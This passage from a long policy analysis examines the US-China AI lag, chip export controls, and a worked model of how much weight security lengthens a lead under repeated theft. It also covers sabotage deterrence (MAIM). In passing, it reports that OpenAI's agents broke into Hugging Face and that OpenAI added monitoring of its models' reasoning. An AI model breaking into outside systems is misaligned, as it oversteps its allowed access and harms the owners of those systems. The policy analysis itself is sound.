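The White House made a similar claim about Kimi K3. Doina Chiacu reported that Michael Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed by Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, later said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on those chips. But Kratsios said only "likely", and he did not name K3 in that sentence. Leo Schwartz reported at the time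 that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips.

If Kratsios is right, Moonshot used some of the best American chips, which helped keep K3's lag to about six months. Moonshot would have been further behind if it had been limited to Chinese chips.

In November 2026 the American government moved to limit Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* describes rules, in effect since 19 November, that require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. The rules also restrict sales to foreign data centres that would give Chinese companies remote access. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, and Megaspeed,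 a cloud company it had been investigating over chips diverted to China.

The sums involved suggest that offshore computing mattered more than the licensed H200 sales. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, a person familiar with the matter said that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue in the following year. The licensed sales were running at less than $10 billion a year. The forecast presumably includes some chips meant for non-Chinese customers, and Nvidia expects to sell the chips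 elsewhere.

These rules are too recent to have affected any measured lag. If they work, Chinese developers' training compute will grow more slowly from 2027, and the lag should start to lengthen some months later.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off access to offshore data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and disrupts distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't match that year's major advances until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government leaves the gaps in its controls open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China then makes up for its less capable models through faster adoption at home and cheap exports.

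Anthropic also argues that an advantage in compute grows over time. Finding better methods takes many experiments, which require chips, so the side with more chips improves its methods faster. This effect should become stronger as models do more of the research.

The paper doesn't show how Anthropic arrived at 12 to 24 months. With the elevenfold compute advantage and g = 15, the formula gives a lag of about 11 months, or 13 if Chinese methods are six months old, so the lower end looks reasonable. The upper end would require the controls to work far better than they have so far. For an elevenfold advantage to last 24 months, China's effective compute could grow only 3.3-fold a year. Methods alone may provide threefold growth, so Chinese training compute would have to almost stop growing, or Chinese methods would have to fall well behind.

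Anthropic has a commercial interest in this outcome, since cheap Chinese models could reduce what it can charge. Its argument that compute is important doesn't depend on its motives, but the 24-month figure has little support beyond Anthropic's own claim.

McGuire, who puts the lead at six to eight months, also expects tighter controls to lengthen it. He worked on export controls in the Biden administration, so he too is defending a policy he helped make.

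### Whether controls spur substitution

Critics of export controls argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times in May 2025 that "export controls gave them the spirit" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling American chips would discourage companies such as Huawei from trying so hard to catch up. Nvidia stood to earn billions from those sales, but officials also found the argument persuasive. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up their chip development after 2022, and that Washington approved the H200 partly to slow that development.

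The H200 episode is evidence against Huang's remedy. Washington offered the chips, and Beijing refused most of them to protect domestic producers. Anthropic adds that China launched its main chip industry programmes years before the controls began. China seems determined to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them, so selling more would increase its computing power now without doing much to weaken Huawei.

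That determination also makes it hard to believe that the controls will work forever. Rostoum expects them to gain American companies "a handful of years" before China, with its money and talent, produces competitive chips. But Anthropic points out that Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and can't make enough of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Both problems are obstacles to a quick recovery, though neither is obviously permanent.

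A shortage of computing power can encourage better methods as well as better chips. DeepSeek's removal of the critic network may be an example, but DeepSeek published the method, so its American competitors could use it too.

Much of the disagreement is about when transformative AI will arrive. Anthropic expects AI capable of transforming economies and armies by about 2028, and if it is right, the period that matters most falls within the next few years. If such systems arrive in the late 2030s, China may by then have a chip industry that export controls cannot affect.

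## How many months weight security adds

Weight security stops a rival from temporarily narrowing the gap by stealing a model, so its value depends on how often such thefts would otherwise succeed and how long each one would help. Unlike chip controls, limits on distillation and better-kept research secrets, it can't lengthen the rival's baseline lag, which is the time the rival would need to catch up without the leader's weights.

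### A calculation for repeated thefts

The calculation below gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it doesn't come from any published work. It uses three quantities, all in months:

- L is the baseline lag.
- a is the age of the stolen model when the thief gets it running.
- T is the time from one successful theft to the next.

As with the single theft described earlier, the lag drops from L to a when the copy starts running, then grows by a month every month until it is back at L. It stays there until the next theft.

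Each theft therefore takes L − a months off the lag at first, and this reduction shrinks steadily to zero over the following L − a months. On a graph it forms a triangle with an area of (L − a)² ÷ 2. Spreading that area over the T months between thefts gives

average reduction = (L − a)² ÷ 2T, if L − a is at most T.

If thefts come faster than that, the lag never gets back to L. The reduction starts at L − a and has shrunk by T months when the next copy arrives, so

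average reduction = L − a − T/2, if L − a is more than T.

In the first formula, doubling L − a quadruples the average benefit, because the theft moves the rival forward twice as far and the advantage lasts twice as long.

### Three cases

In each case below, the thief succeeds once every 12 months (T = 12). RAND's 2024 report allows about a year for a standard operation by a leading state, although such a state can run many operations at once.

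In the first case, the rival steals a model that is already on sale. Its baseline lag is seven months, close to 80,000 Hours' overall estimate and to AISI's result on a simulated network attack. The stolen model is three months old when the rival starts running it, so the lag falls to three months. It climbs back to seven over the next four months and stays there for the remaining eight months of the year. Averaged over the year, the theft shortens the lag by 0.7 months.

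In the second case, the leader uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, about as long as Anthropic seems to have held back Mythos-level ability from general sale. That raises the baseline lag to 11 months. A thief with good access might be running a copy two months after the leader finishes the model. The average reduction in the lag is then 3.4 months.

The third case assumes that the United States has largely closed the other routes and that the baseline lag is therefore 18 months, the middle of the range in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028. This is optimistic, because 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and the formula for compute and lag converts that to a lag of only about 12 months if methods are equally good. With a copy that is three months old, the lag varies between three and 15 months, which is on average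 nine months shorter than the baseline.

| Case | L | a | Largest reduction | Average, theft every year | Average, theft every five years | Lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, other routes open | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Internal model, other routes open | 11 | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Other routes largely closed | 18 | 3 | 15 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

(The last column shows the difference between the two averages, rounded after subtracting.)

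The values of a are for a thief who also gets some of the code for running the model. A commenter on the forum post *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing* guessed that someone with only a list of labelled numbers would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years to get the model running, depending on how unusual the architecture was. The commenter added that Google's Gemma took a fair amount of work to get running properly, even though the programmers had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. But the commenter thought that real thieves would probably take important parts of the code as well. A developer that guards its code as closely as its weights could therefore delay a thief's use of a stolen copy by several months.

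Averages also don't reflect that a thief can choose when to steal. A state that wants the best available hacking tool during a particular crisis cares about the largest reduction, which is four months even in the released-model case, and it may not mind that the advantage disappears a few months later.

### Why other protections make weight security worth more

Suppose better security lengthens the interval between thefts from one year to five, as it might if only a top-priority operation lasting several years could succeed. In the released-model case, this adds about half a month to the average lead. That is much less than the uncertainty in the measured lag, which could be anywhere from four to eight months. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has argued that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". Even if he is right, half a month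 is a small gain from one of the most demanding security programmes a company could undertake.

With the other routes largely closed, the same improvement adds about seven months. The two kinds of protection are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, as the average leads show:

| | Theft every year | Theft every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Other routes open (L = 7) | 6.3 months | 6.9 months |
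| Other routes largely closed (L = 18) | 9.0 months | 16.1 months |

Better weight security alone adds half a month to the lead, and closing rivals' other routes to catching up, through chip controls and secrecy, adds 2.7 months. Doing both adds 9.8 months, about three times the sum of the separate gains. Chip controls and secrecy lose most of their benefit if rivals can keep stealing the leader's models. Weight security also adds little when rivals can catch up in seven months without stealing them.

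The other routes are still open, so the situation today for models already on sale is much closer to the top row of the table than the bottom row.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the two kinds of security as complements for a different reason. Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, so a developer that wants to protect its methods has to secure its weights first and then add further measures. They also think a company might reasonably aim for level 4 security for its weights and only level 2 for its methods, if it considers the weights a likelier target. On the calculation above, that combination does little to lengthen a lead, because if the methods leak, rivals' baseline lag shrinks and the expensive weight security can add less time. It could still be a sensible choice for a company mainly worried about what a thief might do with a dangerous model.

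Chinese open-weight models limit the baseline lag of every other country too, even those with no frontier developers. As long as Chinese companies publish their best models, American developers can't gain much of a lead over anyone by securing their own weights, unless the Chinese models fall further behind.

Security can also lengthen the lead by making each stolen copy older. If a developer closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres, a thief needs longer to copy a large model, which ages in the meantime. If copying takes three extra months and thefts still succeed every year, the average lead grows by 0.6 months in the released-model case, 1.9 in the internal-model case and three with other routes largely closed. For released models, that is slightly more than the gain from cutting thefts to one every five years. Closing the connections is also far simpler, because researchers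 inside the building seldom need to send whole models out of it.

### What security costs the leader

The 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner was willing to accept sets the leader back 1.2 months a year. If the rival progresses independently, the lead shrinks by the full 1.2 months, more than twice what security adds in the released-model case.

The loss is smaller if the rival depends on the leader. A company that trains on the leader's outputs has to wait longer for better outputs when the leader slows down. If d is the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader's, the cost to the lead is roughly

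1.2 × (1 − d) months.

With d at one half, the slowdown shortens the lead by 0.6 months. A pure imitator would slow down exactly as much as the leader, so the lead would not shrink. But a rival that can imitate so well also has a short baseline lag, so security is likely to lengthen the lead least in this case.

A continuing slowdown also sets the leader back further each year, while the benefit of rarer thefts does not grow. Five years at 90% of full speed put the leader six months behind where it would have been, or three months on average over the period. Against an independent rival, that average loss exceeds the half-month gain for released models and slightly exceeds the 2.7-month gain for internal ones. With the other routes largely closed, security still gives the leader a net gain of about four months. The loss cancels the gain at a slowdown of about 2% for released models, 9% for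 internal models and 24% with the other routes largely closed.

It is hard to say whether real security measures stay below those limits, because the available evidence is mostly qualitative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no percentages, but they expect the measures for protecting methods to have little effect on work at levels 1 and 2, to constrain it noticeably at level 3, and to reshape the whole organisation at levels 4 and 5. At level 4, for instance, staff would need a second person present to open the most sensitive material, could use AI coding assistants only if these ran locally, and would have to take holidays so that colleagues could spot irregularities in their absence.

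The leader gets seven months from its weight security only after somebody has closed the other routes, which costs money and slows research. Protecting methods disrupts research more than protecting weights does, so the most valuable combination in the table of average leads may be much more burdensome than weight security alone.

Thiergart wants the laboratories to be able to reach level 5, but she said that the strict separation of information common in American government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to the AI industry. She also said that government clearances take too long, many technical staff are not American citizens, and few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She considers it an open question whether a company could let people use a model at all under level 5 security. Because she is arguing for more security, she has little reason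 to exaggerate these obstacles. However, she proposes to address them by designing new security methods that suit the industry.

The most concrete figures come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes what the company changed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and moved risky work into more isolated networks one job at a time. The company acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring of models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

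A two-week stop to all progress would set a developer back half a month, as much as the whole gain in the released-model case. OpenAI's pause covered only part of its research, so the pause alone caused a shorter delay, but other delayed work adds to it. If monitoring applied to everything the company's chips do, it would take a sixth of their total computing power. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, losing a sixth would be a one-time setback of about 0.8 months. The real loss is probably smaller, though The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its computing power it monitors.

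These figures are an imperfect guide to the burden of weight security, because OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models. Some of the changes, such as cutting networks off from the internet and giving staff and programs fewer permanent privileges, would also hinder thieves. Monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour would do much less against a foreign spy.

A company that slows down alone to keep ahead of China could also fall behind another American company, because the leading American developers are only a few months apart. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough to continue without one, according to The Next Web. A requirement that applied to all the leading American developers would avoid this problem, but it would slow the whole American frontier.

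Strict security may delay research less as models take over more of it. In the scenario AI 2027, the government demands security clearances within two months, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some of its staff. This does limited damage because AI systems already do most of the work. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Strict security might then cause little delay at about the time a stolen model becomes most valuable, but the developer would still need to have built the secure facilities beforehand.

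### Assumptions that could change the answer

The calculation so far assumes that the thief runs the copy without improving it. If the thief can improve it at a fraction v of the leader's pace, the lag grows by only 1 − v months each month, which has the same effect as shortening the interval between thefts from T to (1 − v) × T. In AI 2027, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace. At that rate, one theft a year keeps the thief as close as two a year would without improvements. If v reaches 1, the lag stays at *a* permanently after a single theft. Lengthening the interval between thefts then adds nothing, so security helps only if it prevents the first one.

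In 2026, v was probably small. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. If a stolen model raised a rival's figure from 1.4 to 1.6 for four months, its engineers would finish work in that time that would otherwise have taken about four and a half months. Research would speed up by less, because faster engineers still have to wait for experiments.

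Limited inference compute helps the leader by reducing what a rival can gain from stolen weights. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For 1,000 researchers, that comes to about $220 million a year at the median rate and $2.6 billion at the higher one. A thief would pay only the running costs, so a large Chinese company could probably afford the median rate. Finding enough chips would be harder, because chips running the stolen model couldn't be used for experiments. If the chip shortage halved the benefit of a theft, it would also halve the months that security adds to the lead. The shortage would matter much less to a military unit that needed only a few copies for hacking.

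Weight security adds more months if thefts would otherwise go undetected. In Dean's forecast the government soon discovers the theft, but an undetected thief could keep its access and copy each new version. Stealing a copy every three months would reduce the average lag by 2.5 months in the released-model case, compared with 0.7 months for one theft a year. A company would gain far more by finding and closing such a leak than by making rare thefts slightly rarer, which is a good reason to spend on detection.

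Frequent hidden thefts could also have distorted the measured lags. If a rival stole a model every six months, and each model was three months old when stolen, its average lag would be six months whether its baseline lag was nine months or 20. A rival that seems to need six months to catch up could depend heavily on stolen models. The measured lags alone can't rule this out, but nothing public suggests thefts that regular, and they would affect the measured lags only if the thief released models as good as its copies.

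Several thieves would also shorten the effective interval between thefts. If two rivals each steal a model once a year, six months apart, the lead over the closer one is the same as if a single rival stole a model every six months. But a second thief matters only if it can use what it steals. In AI 2027, Russia fails to steal Agent-2, and the research secrets it does steal are of little use because it has no major AI project.

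The table shows how many months better security adds to the average lead under each assumption. In every row except the last, better security reduces thefts to one every five years per thief.

| Assumption | Released model | Internal model | Other routes largely closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thief, one theft a year before the improvement | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Few chips halve the thief's benefit | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
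| Two thieves, or one that improves its copy at half the leader's pace | 1.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Undetected theft every three months before the improvement | 2.4 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| The thief keeps pace after one theft, and security prevents it | 4 | 9 | 15 |

Using stolen models for research would most change how many months security adds, because it could make a temporary gain permanent. Even in the released-model case, it would raise the time security saves from half a month to four months. For 2026 models, undetected access is the larger worry, because a thief can already exploit it while v is still small.

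The calculation also leaves out sabotage. Thiergart argues that security matters even if China has nearly caught up, because a rival could damage a model or its training data, perhaps so subtly that the developer wastes months before noticing. She thinks that once AI systems speed up their own development, a leader that lost even a short time this way might never regain its position. Much of the security that keeps thieves out would also make sabotage harder, so it could lengthen a developer's expected lead by more than the theft figures suggest, but nobody knows how likely sabotage is.

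### Comparison with AI 2027

AI 2027 and Dean's forecast give figures in months to compare with these results. In the scenario, China is about six months behind before the theft in February 2027 and two months behind in August, so half a year after the theft it is still four months closer.

By the basic calculation, the benefit of the theft is much shorter. With a baseline lag of six months and a copy one month old, DeepCent would be six months behind again by July. If it could improve the copy at half the leader's pace, it would be about four months behind in August. In the scenario it is only two months behind, partly because Chinese spies also supply research secrets, including the design of Agent-3. Weight theft alone may thus account for only around half of the four months gained. In that case, better weight security would have saved OpenBrain about two months.

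Each month of lag also represents more progress as time passes, because AI speeds up OpenBrain's research more and more. The six-month lag at the end of 2026 corresponds to about a year of progress in methods at the ordinary human pace. The two-month lag the following summer, after the theft, corresponds to at least 20 months, so China is further behind in capability even though it is closer in time.

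## Whether a secured lead is one that rivals would fear

Rivals can see a protective measure as preparation for dominance. Missile defence, for example, alarmed nuclear states that relied on retaliation, because a country that could stop retaliatory missiles might feel free to strike first. Securing AI weights could cause similar alarm, but only if rivals believe it makes the lead last.

On the estimates above, better security lengthens the lead by about half a month for models already on sale, nearly three months for internal models, and about seven months if rivals' other routes are largely closed. Whether a rival would fear that extra time depends on what the leader could do with it.

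### How long a lead has to last

A lead is dangerous to a rival if it lasts longer than the leader needs to turn it into military or economic advantage, because the leader then has that advantage while the rival still lacks an equally good model. If the lead is shorter, the rival gets such a model before the leader has gained much from its own, and can use it to work on countermeasures.

This is only a first test, because the rival also needs time to put its model to use. If that takes V months, the leader has the resulting weapon or industry to itself for

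L + V − U months.

If the lead is seven months and both countries need three years to develop a weapon with the model's help, the leader's weapon enters service seven months before the rival's. If the rival needs only 29 months, both weapons enter service at the same time. A month gained in adoption is therefore worth as much as a month gained in model development, so a rival that adopts AI quickly has less to fear from a secured lead.

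For rivals to fear the lead, the leader must also be able to do something lasting before it ends. A seven-month lead would worry a large state if it let the leader find all of that state's missile submarines, but not much if it only produced a slightly better drone.

### Turning a better model into power

Many people with experience of government think U is long. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security. They often described the decisive factor as adoption, meaning whether armed forces can build AI into their doctrine, operations and decisions. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut. The paper presents this view as the interviewees' opinion, not as OpenAI's own finding.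 The interviewees know how slowly large organisations change, but nobody has much experience of a technology that might take over some of the work of adopting it.

AI's limited effect so far supports them. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI, which in a single day could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet this output has not changed the foundations of national power. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the models may not be good enough, or that people may not have learned how to use them. Factory owners also had to learn how to use electricity, which at first they simply substituted for a central source of mechanical power.

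Physical work causes further delay. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr points out that people have to validate scientific discoveries and manufacture new goods before a country gains much from them. He expects this to take years for many of the advantages AI offers. He also expects progress to be uneven, with smaller gains in complicated areas such as biology and strategic decision-making, so no country would get ahead in everything at once.

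Economic gains may be slow too. Pruet and colleagues cite modelling by Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years if human-level AI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Even that is several times as long as the present American lead.

Some analysts reject the idea of a race with a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) calls it a long effort by the whole of society. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that weapons have usually spread quickly to other states able to build them, and that AI will spread faster still. More recent work from RAND suggests that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes. These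 are all judgments based on history and general reasoning.

Hacking is the clearest exception, because an attacker can use a working exploit the same day. Anthropic's hacking lead with Mythos Preview lasted between four and six months, far longer than an intelligence service would need to start using such a model, so it already passes the first test. But software owners repair flaws, and Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear power could probably harden its weapons against cyberattack well enough to keep its ability to retaliate. A country with a hacking lead could therefore seriously damage a rival without becoming dominant.

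### Why a lead of a few months can still alarm

A short lead can contain a large gap in capability if progress is fast enough. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, and the rival stays L months behind. The leader's model can then complete tasks

2^(L/d)

times as long as the rival's. If the length doubles every four months, which is close to the present pace, a four-month lead is a factor of 2. If it doubled every month, the same lead would be a factor of 16. The leader's model could then do eight working days' work on its own when the rival's could manage only half a day's.

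The table applies this to the months that security might add to the lead.

| Months of lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (added by security, released models) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2.7 (added by security, internal models) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7.1 (added by security, other routes largely closed) | 3.4 | 12 | 137 |

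For released models, the extra half month hardly matters even at the fastest pace. For internal models, it would be hard for a rival to ignore the gain if progress became that fast. (Monthly doubling is hypothetical, and a model that completes tasks 16 times as long doesn't make its owner 16 times as powerful.)

Military research could also speed up. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, giving navies a century's worth of progress by 2040. Nuclear missile submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, and navies plan and build them over decades. At ten times the normal speed, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of ordinary research, though the leader would still have to build and deploy the sensors.

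Some advantages appear suddenly when a system crosses a threshold. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning, where a "trap" is a move that looks good until its bad consequences appear several decisions later. If one side's AI can reliably look 12 decisions ahead and the other's only nine, a trap whose consequences appear at the tenth decision would catch only the second side. A small difference in how far ahead the systems can plan would then have a large effect, but the argument is theoretical and the paper gives no example from a real operation.

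The most alarming possibility is that the leader's AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". They argue that it could take one country from a lead of a few months to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, before anyone else caught up. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". (Amodei has a commercial reason to believe this, since it makes being slightly ahead very valuable.)

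The danger of a six-month lead would then depend on how long the recursion takes. If it takes three months, the leader has superintelligence three months before its rival can begin. If it takes two years, the rival begins its own recursion while the leader still has 18 months to go. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, while David Abecassis, a critic they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks. The record of Chinese developers following American ones can't show how long it would take, because nobody has yet fully automated AI research.

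A rival's beliefs about how quickly AI's benefits will arrive matter as much as the true speed. Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one of which is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI or wait. The country behind would lose more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits come gradually, but it has a stronger reason to attack first if they come abruptly. A government that thinks it has time to respond is therefore less likely to attack, even if it is wrong.

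### The case for deterrence by sabotage

The best-known attempt to plan for such fears is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

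Their argument starts from two ways a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state. A rival that keeps control of it can dominate everyone else, and a rival that loses control puts everyone in danger, including its own allies. A state that expects either outcome has reason to stop the project before it finishes. It might begin with spying and covert tampering that spoils a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from trying to race ahead.

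Hendrycks and colleagues themselves draw the parallel with missile defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against ballistic missiles, which left each side open to retaliation. Under MAIM, AI projects have to remain similarly vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want weights kept away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but they think security that could keep out a superpower is implausible and that pursuing it would raise the risk of escalation.

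They also list stealing weights among the steps a worried state could take. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who writes as one of the strategy's authors, says that stealing weights is arguably sabotage because it narrows the capability gap between the two states. On this view, a security programme that stops theft removes one of a rival's milder options and leaves the violent ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja make the most direct claim about theft. They write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The claim fits China less well, because its own developers are only about six months behind. Even Russia can download Chinese open-weight models that are nearly as close to the frontier, so American weight security alone would not leave it far behind.

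### Objections to the strategy

Critics doubt that sabotage could stop a determined state. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that a developer can restart a spoiled training run from its last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

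However, a close follower may only need to cause a delay. If China is six months behind and sabotage delays American developers by six months while Chinese developers carry on, the lead disappears. A country two years behind would have to cause a much longer delay. The countries that could gain most from brief sabotage therefore have the least reason to fear the leader.

The saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might therefore treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff.

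It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. AI improves in small steps, so a developer can approach fully automated research without doing anything that obviously justifies bombing it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the strategy assumes. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

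Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without their strategy. They add that vague threats can deter, since no country has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack even though the United States has never specified which attack would bring a nuclear response. This is a fair answer to the demand for precise limits, but it is less convincing on whether rivals could see a limit being crossed, because a failed power grid is obvious within minutes, whereas an internal model that has begun to do its own research might not be visible from outside.

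RAND's analysts draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace held because each side knew that the other's forces would survive a first strike and hit back. He would therefore protect data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them, so that no one could expect to gain by attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry. They blame the dangerous race on the belief that the first country to build human-level AI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

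Weight security resembles missile defence in some ways and a hardened missile silo in others. A silo lets its owner retaliate, but unlike the missile inside, a protected AI project keeps improving. If progress is gradual, Mazarr's comparison seems to fit better, because the project never gets far enough ahead to threaten anyone's survival. If AI research becomes automated and fast, protecting the project also protects a possible route to dominance, and rivals would have more reason to see it as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

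### Whether closing off theft encourages sabotage

Suppose a rival thinks the leader has a probability p of turning its lead into lasting dominance, and that stealing the leader's weights would lower this to q. Preventing theft then raises the danger the rival faces by p − q, and the larger this difference is, the more reason the rival has for sabotage.

Two examples with invented numbers show the effect. If the rival can follow within months by other means, legal or illegal, preventing weight theft might raise the danger from 1% to 2%. If chip controls and secrecy have left the rival far behind, preventing theft might raise it from 10% to 30%. Weight security would therefore alarm rivals most when it adds most to the lead.

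Rivals have less reason to steal from the leader or sabotage it when they can easily keep up. A company that can match a model in six months gains little by stealing it, and its government gains little by risking a war to slow the leader down. Chinese developers that distill American models would even lose a source of training data if sabotage stopped American progress. This restraint depends on rivals expecting to keep up, and it would weaken if they thought the leader was about to automate its research.

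A rival also learns from theft what the leader has. A government that knows an American company's best internal model is only slightly better than the released one has less reason to panic, while a government that can't find out may assume the internal model is much better. But theft can also show a saboteur which systems to attack, so preventing theft doesn't necessarily make sabotage more likely.

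Some security measures prevent theft without preventing sabotage. A limit on how fast data can leave a building, for instance, does not protect the data centre, its power supply or its cooling. Others, such as isolated networks and strict vetting of staff, also block covert tampering. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, "a dangerously unstable situation". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and disrupt them.

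A government worried about escalation could therefore start with limits on data leaving the building, which already seemed a worthwhile way to protect the lead. It could also let rivals learn more about its models' capabilities without giving them the weights. Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are. But inspections would give outsiders some access to sensitive buildings, which a company trying to reach SL5 would resist.

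### Chinese reactions to American restrictions

Chinese companies have reacted to restricted American models mainly by trying to match them. Z.ai's work on the hacking skills of GLM-5.3 suggests the company expected to catch up.

Chinese scholars have objected more to American rules against distillation. Xiao Qian, a scholar of international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (April 2026) that Washington now considers slowing its competitors as important as staying ahead. She worries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are gaining the power to decide which countries get advanced AI, and that poorer countries will have to accept their terms. She asks how to stop security arguments from becoming "tools of exclusion", and wants China to build its own computing power, data and models while keeping international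 exchange open.

A month later, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) made the same complaint more combatively. It accuses American companies of asking the government to protect their investments, and of a double standard, because the American coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The parallel is weaker than the essay implies, since Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5. The essay predicts that the crackdown will at first make the late stages of training more expensive and good synthetic data scarcer, and will later push Chinese developers towards more fundamental research.

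The Chinese government has made a vaguer threat. In September 2026, it promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the distillation claims to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The article doesn't specify the countermeasures. The word "contain" suggests that Beijing was objecting to an attempt to hold back its industry, and the article doesn't mention a fear of military attack.

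Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips also fits a fear of dependence. Beijing was also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, which is closer to a fear of attack, but that worry was about American hardware inside Chinese data centres.

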